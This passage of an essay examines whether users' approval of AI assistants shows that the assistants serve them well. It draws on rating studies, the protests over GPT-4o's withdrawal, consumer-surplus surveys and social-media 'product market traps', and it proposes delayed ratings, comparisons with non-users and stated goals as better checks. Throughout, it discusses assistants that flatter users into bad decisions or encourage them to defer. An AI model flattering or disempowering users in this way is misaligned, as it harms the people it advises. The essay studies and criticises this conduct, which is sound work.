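The ratings don't establish that users prefer assistants that are bad for them. A frightened person may get real comfort from a conversation that the classifier flags. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The researchers also didn't measure whether Claude had given people a taste for such conversations. Users often asked for verdicts and scripts outright, and the researchers suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who arrives with that desire will approve of an assistant that indulges it, even if the assistant hasn't changed her.

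Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass this preference on to the assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used a preference model, a kind of reward model, to select the best of up to 32 replies to each. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting replies this way did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. The model was therefore a better guide than thumbs-up ratings alone, but it offered little protection on these prompts.

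### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people protested again.

A protest takes more effort than a thumbs-up, and many of the protesters had tried both models. It would be unfair to attribute their protest entirely to attachment. Someone who had spent months working out how to draft a novel with GPT-4o would have a practical reason to object to losing it.

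But withdrawing an assistant that was warm and did people little good could have provoked much the same protest. In the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants, the warm ones made people sadder to say goodbye, even as their lead in enjoyment shrank. Protests against a model's withdrawal probably reflect that sadness, so they are better evidence of how much people want the model than of what it does for them. They don't show that GPT-4o was bad for its users either, since people also protest when a council closes a good library. And most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users said nothing, so the protesters may not have been typical.

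Losing the model hurt people who were attached to it, whatever their attachment proves about the model. That is a good reason for a company to give plenty of notice before withdrawing a model.

### What people would accept to give assistants up

People give up nothing when they rate a product, so economists often ask how much they would have to be paid to go without it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked American users whether they would accept money to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. In March 2026, each of the 1,908 respondents saw one offer, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each offer, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus,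 the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. David Nguyen's web page of the same title updates the annual estimate to $183 billion as of July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value each placed on the tools had fallen slightly.

Users' valuations differed widely from the average. The median was only $11.40, so half of users would have given up their assistants for that much or less, while 12% refused even $500. There was a similar gap in earlier figures. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024, but in a small survey that December the median was 52 cents. These medians are evidence against the idea that assistants have made most of their users dependent, since dependent users would presumably ask for more than $11.40.

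The figures are harder to interpret for frequent users. A smoker would want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Ruth would probably ask for more in April than in January, partly because she has found the assistant useful and partly because she has stopped talking to the person it replaced. The median valuation was $36.90 higher among frequent users than among infrequent users, which could reflect usefulness, habit or both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their work is "not a full welfare analysis" and leaves out effects such as digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise. The survey question was also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would.

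### Products that people use but would rather did not exist

Economists measuring consumer surplus also usually assume that everyone else keeps using the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be misleading, because going without a popular product may be unpleasant precisely when other people have it. They ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. Both platforms made students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers accounted for the harm to people who don't use a platform that others use. Some active users preferred that the platform not exist. The researchers call this a product market trap. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), they commit to this claim only for "at least" the students in the experiment.

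According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a blog post about the study, users would pay an average of $24 to eliminate TikTok and $6 to eliminate Instagram. The post attributes this to addictive and coercive design. The study's abstract instead attributes it to the disadvantage of being left out, which doesn't require any change in taste. A student can understand clearly that she uses TikTok because her friends do, and wish that none of them did.

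Anita could be in a similar position at the insurance firm. If her colleagues kept their assistants, she would fall behind without hers, so she might want $200 to give it up for a month but still vote to remove every assistant from the office. Ruth's evening conversations are less likely to be this kind of trap, because her neighbours' use of assistants doesn't make hers any more necessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't ask people whether they would prefer that nobody had these tools, so their survey can't show how common Anita's position is.

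### Ways to make approval more independent

A company could get better evidence by asking people later. By autumn, Ruth will have paid some rent and may think differently about the advice she got in March. Thumbs-up buttons miss a lot of regret because people often regret a message after the conversation ends and may never return to say so. In the earlier example, if a delay reduced approval of bad assistants from 80% to 50% without affecting approval of good ones, a user's approval would raise the probability that the assistant is good from 50% to 64%, instead of to 53%.

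But if Ruth uses the assistant every evening until autumn, the delay also gives it more time to change her taste. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, since a garden centre can fail because of a wet summer or a bad lease. A company that releases a new model every few months also can't wait three years to find out how the last one affected small businesses.

Another approach is to compare users with people who haven't used the assistant. Shop owners who had never tried one could rate the reply to Ruth's plan after reading both, without knowing where the reply came from. If they rated it much lower than she did, her taste might have changed. It would be better still for researchers to give some people access and not others, then compare how the two groups did. Rojas (2025) reports a similar comparison at a university, where students in a class with structured access to AI rated their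 course more highly but did no better in exams. The ratings reflected something about how the students felt, but the university needed the exams to find out what they had learned.

Comparing users with people who have never used an assistant can reveal tastes that the assistant created, but it will miss existing weaknesses that the assistant exploits. Other influences have shaped non-users' tastes too, and most non-users enjoy being agreed with. In the experiments on quarrels, people preferred the agreeable model after a single conversation. Non-users are also becoming scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 56% of American adults used generative AI by late 2025, and those who still avoid it may be unusual in other ways.

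Trials of alternatives have a different advantage, because the person makes the comparison herself. Ruth could spend a month with her usual assistant and a month with a blunter one, in an order decided by a coin toss, and then choose. A one-afternoon trial would favour the warmer assistant, since warm assistants lost most of their early lead in appeal within a month. The alternatives also have to differ, and rival assistants may not if their makers all train them on users' approval, so Ruth might learn more from a few meetings with a solicitor.

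A month of blunt advice might also change her taste. If people preferred whichever assistant they had used last, blunt or agreeable, the company would know that it couldn't rely on their preference for either one.

Finally, the company could ask people what they want to achieve before they start, and later check whether they achieved it. Ruth might write that she wants to open the garden centre without risking her house, and to stay on good terms with her family. This requires no theory of needs, because Ruth sets the standards herself. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences that people state deliberately from those that software infers from their behaviour, and they don't assume that an assistant built on inferred preferences gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

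Stated goals take effort to write, and vague ones are easy to meet. Martin's goal might be "someone to talk to", which almost any chatbot satisfies. People also change their goals for good reasons. If Ruth crosses out the line about her family in June, she may have realised something about them, or months of being told she was right may have made them seem less important, and we can't tell which from her original goals.

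These methods go wrong in different ways, so a company has more reason to trust approval that holds up under several of them than approval that holds up under repeated use of one. If the company chooses the questions and publishes only the answers it likes, it is again judging its own work. Someone who gains nothing from a good result should choose the questions in advance and publish the answers whatever they are.

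### From satisfied users to the authority to decide

Even if the checks produced excellent evidence that the assistant is good for Ruth, that evidence wouldn't give the company authority over how she takes advice, any more than a correct theory of her needs would.

Ruth gave five stars to some advice about a garden centre. Nobody asked her how much weight users' approval should have in training, and she may not know that anyone decides this. Her ratings therefore don't amount to permission for the way they are used in training.

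The company does have a more ordinary right to design its own product within the law, as a baker has a right to choose his recipes, and that right doesn't depend on satisfied customers. But if someone says the bread is making people ill, the baker can't refute her by citing his right to choose recipes or the queue outside. Similarly, a company accused of making an assistant that flatters users into bad decisions can't refute the charge just by citing satisfied users, because flattery would satisfy them too. It also needs to report what it found when it checked whether the charge was true.

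How much evidence the company needs beyond users' approval depends on the decision. If users like larger text, the company can probably just make the text larger, since people are unlikely to keep liking a size that doesn't help them. It needs more evidence about how the assistant gives advice on debts or family quarrels, because people may well approve of a harmful manner. Some of the harm may also fall on others, such as Ruth's future employees, and her approval can't substitute for theirs, however independently she formed it.

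Even so, neither the company nor its critics can disregard what users say. Users' approval still has some weight after it is discounted, and Ruth's right to decide how to spend her evenings doesn't depend on whether she is a reliable judge of software. Rossi thinks that people subject to political power should judge whether it is justified, once they can see their situation reasonably clearly, because they are best placed to know what it does to them. Users have a similar claim to be heard about an assistant. A company would be applying the argument selectively if it dismissed protests over a withdrawn model because it had created the users' attachment, then quoted equally shaped ratings when it launched the next one.
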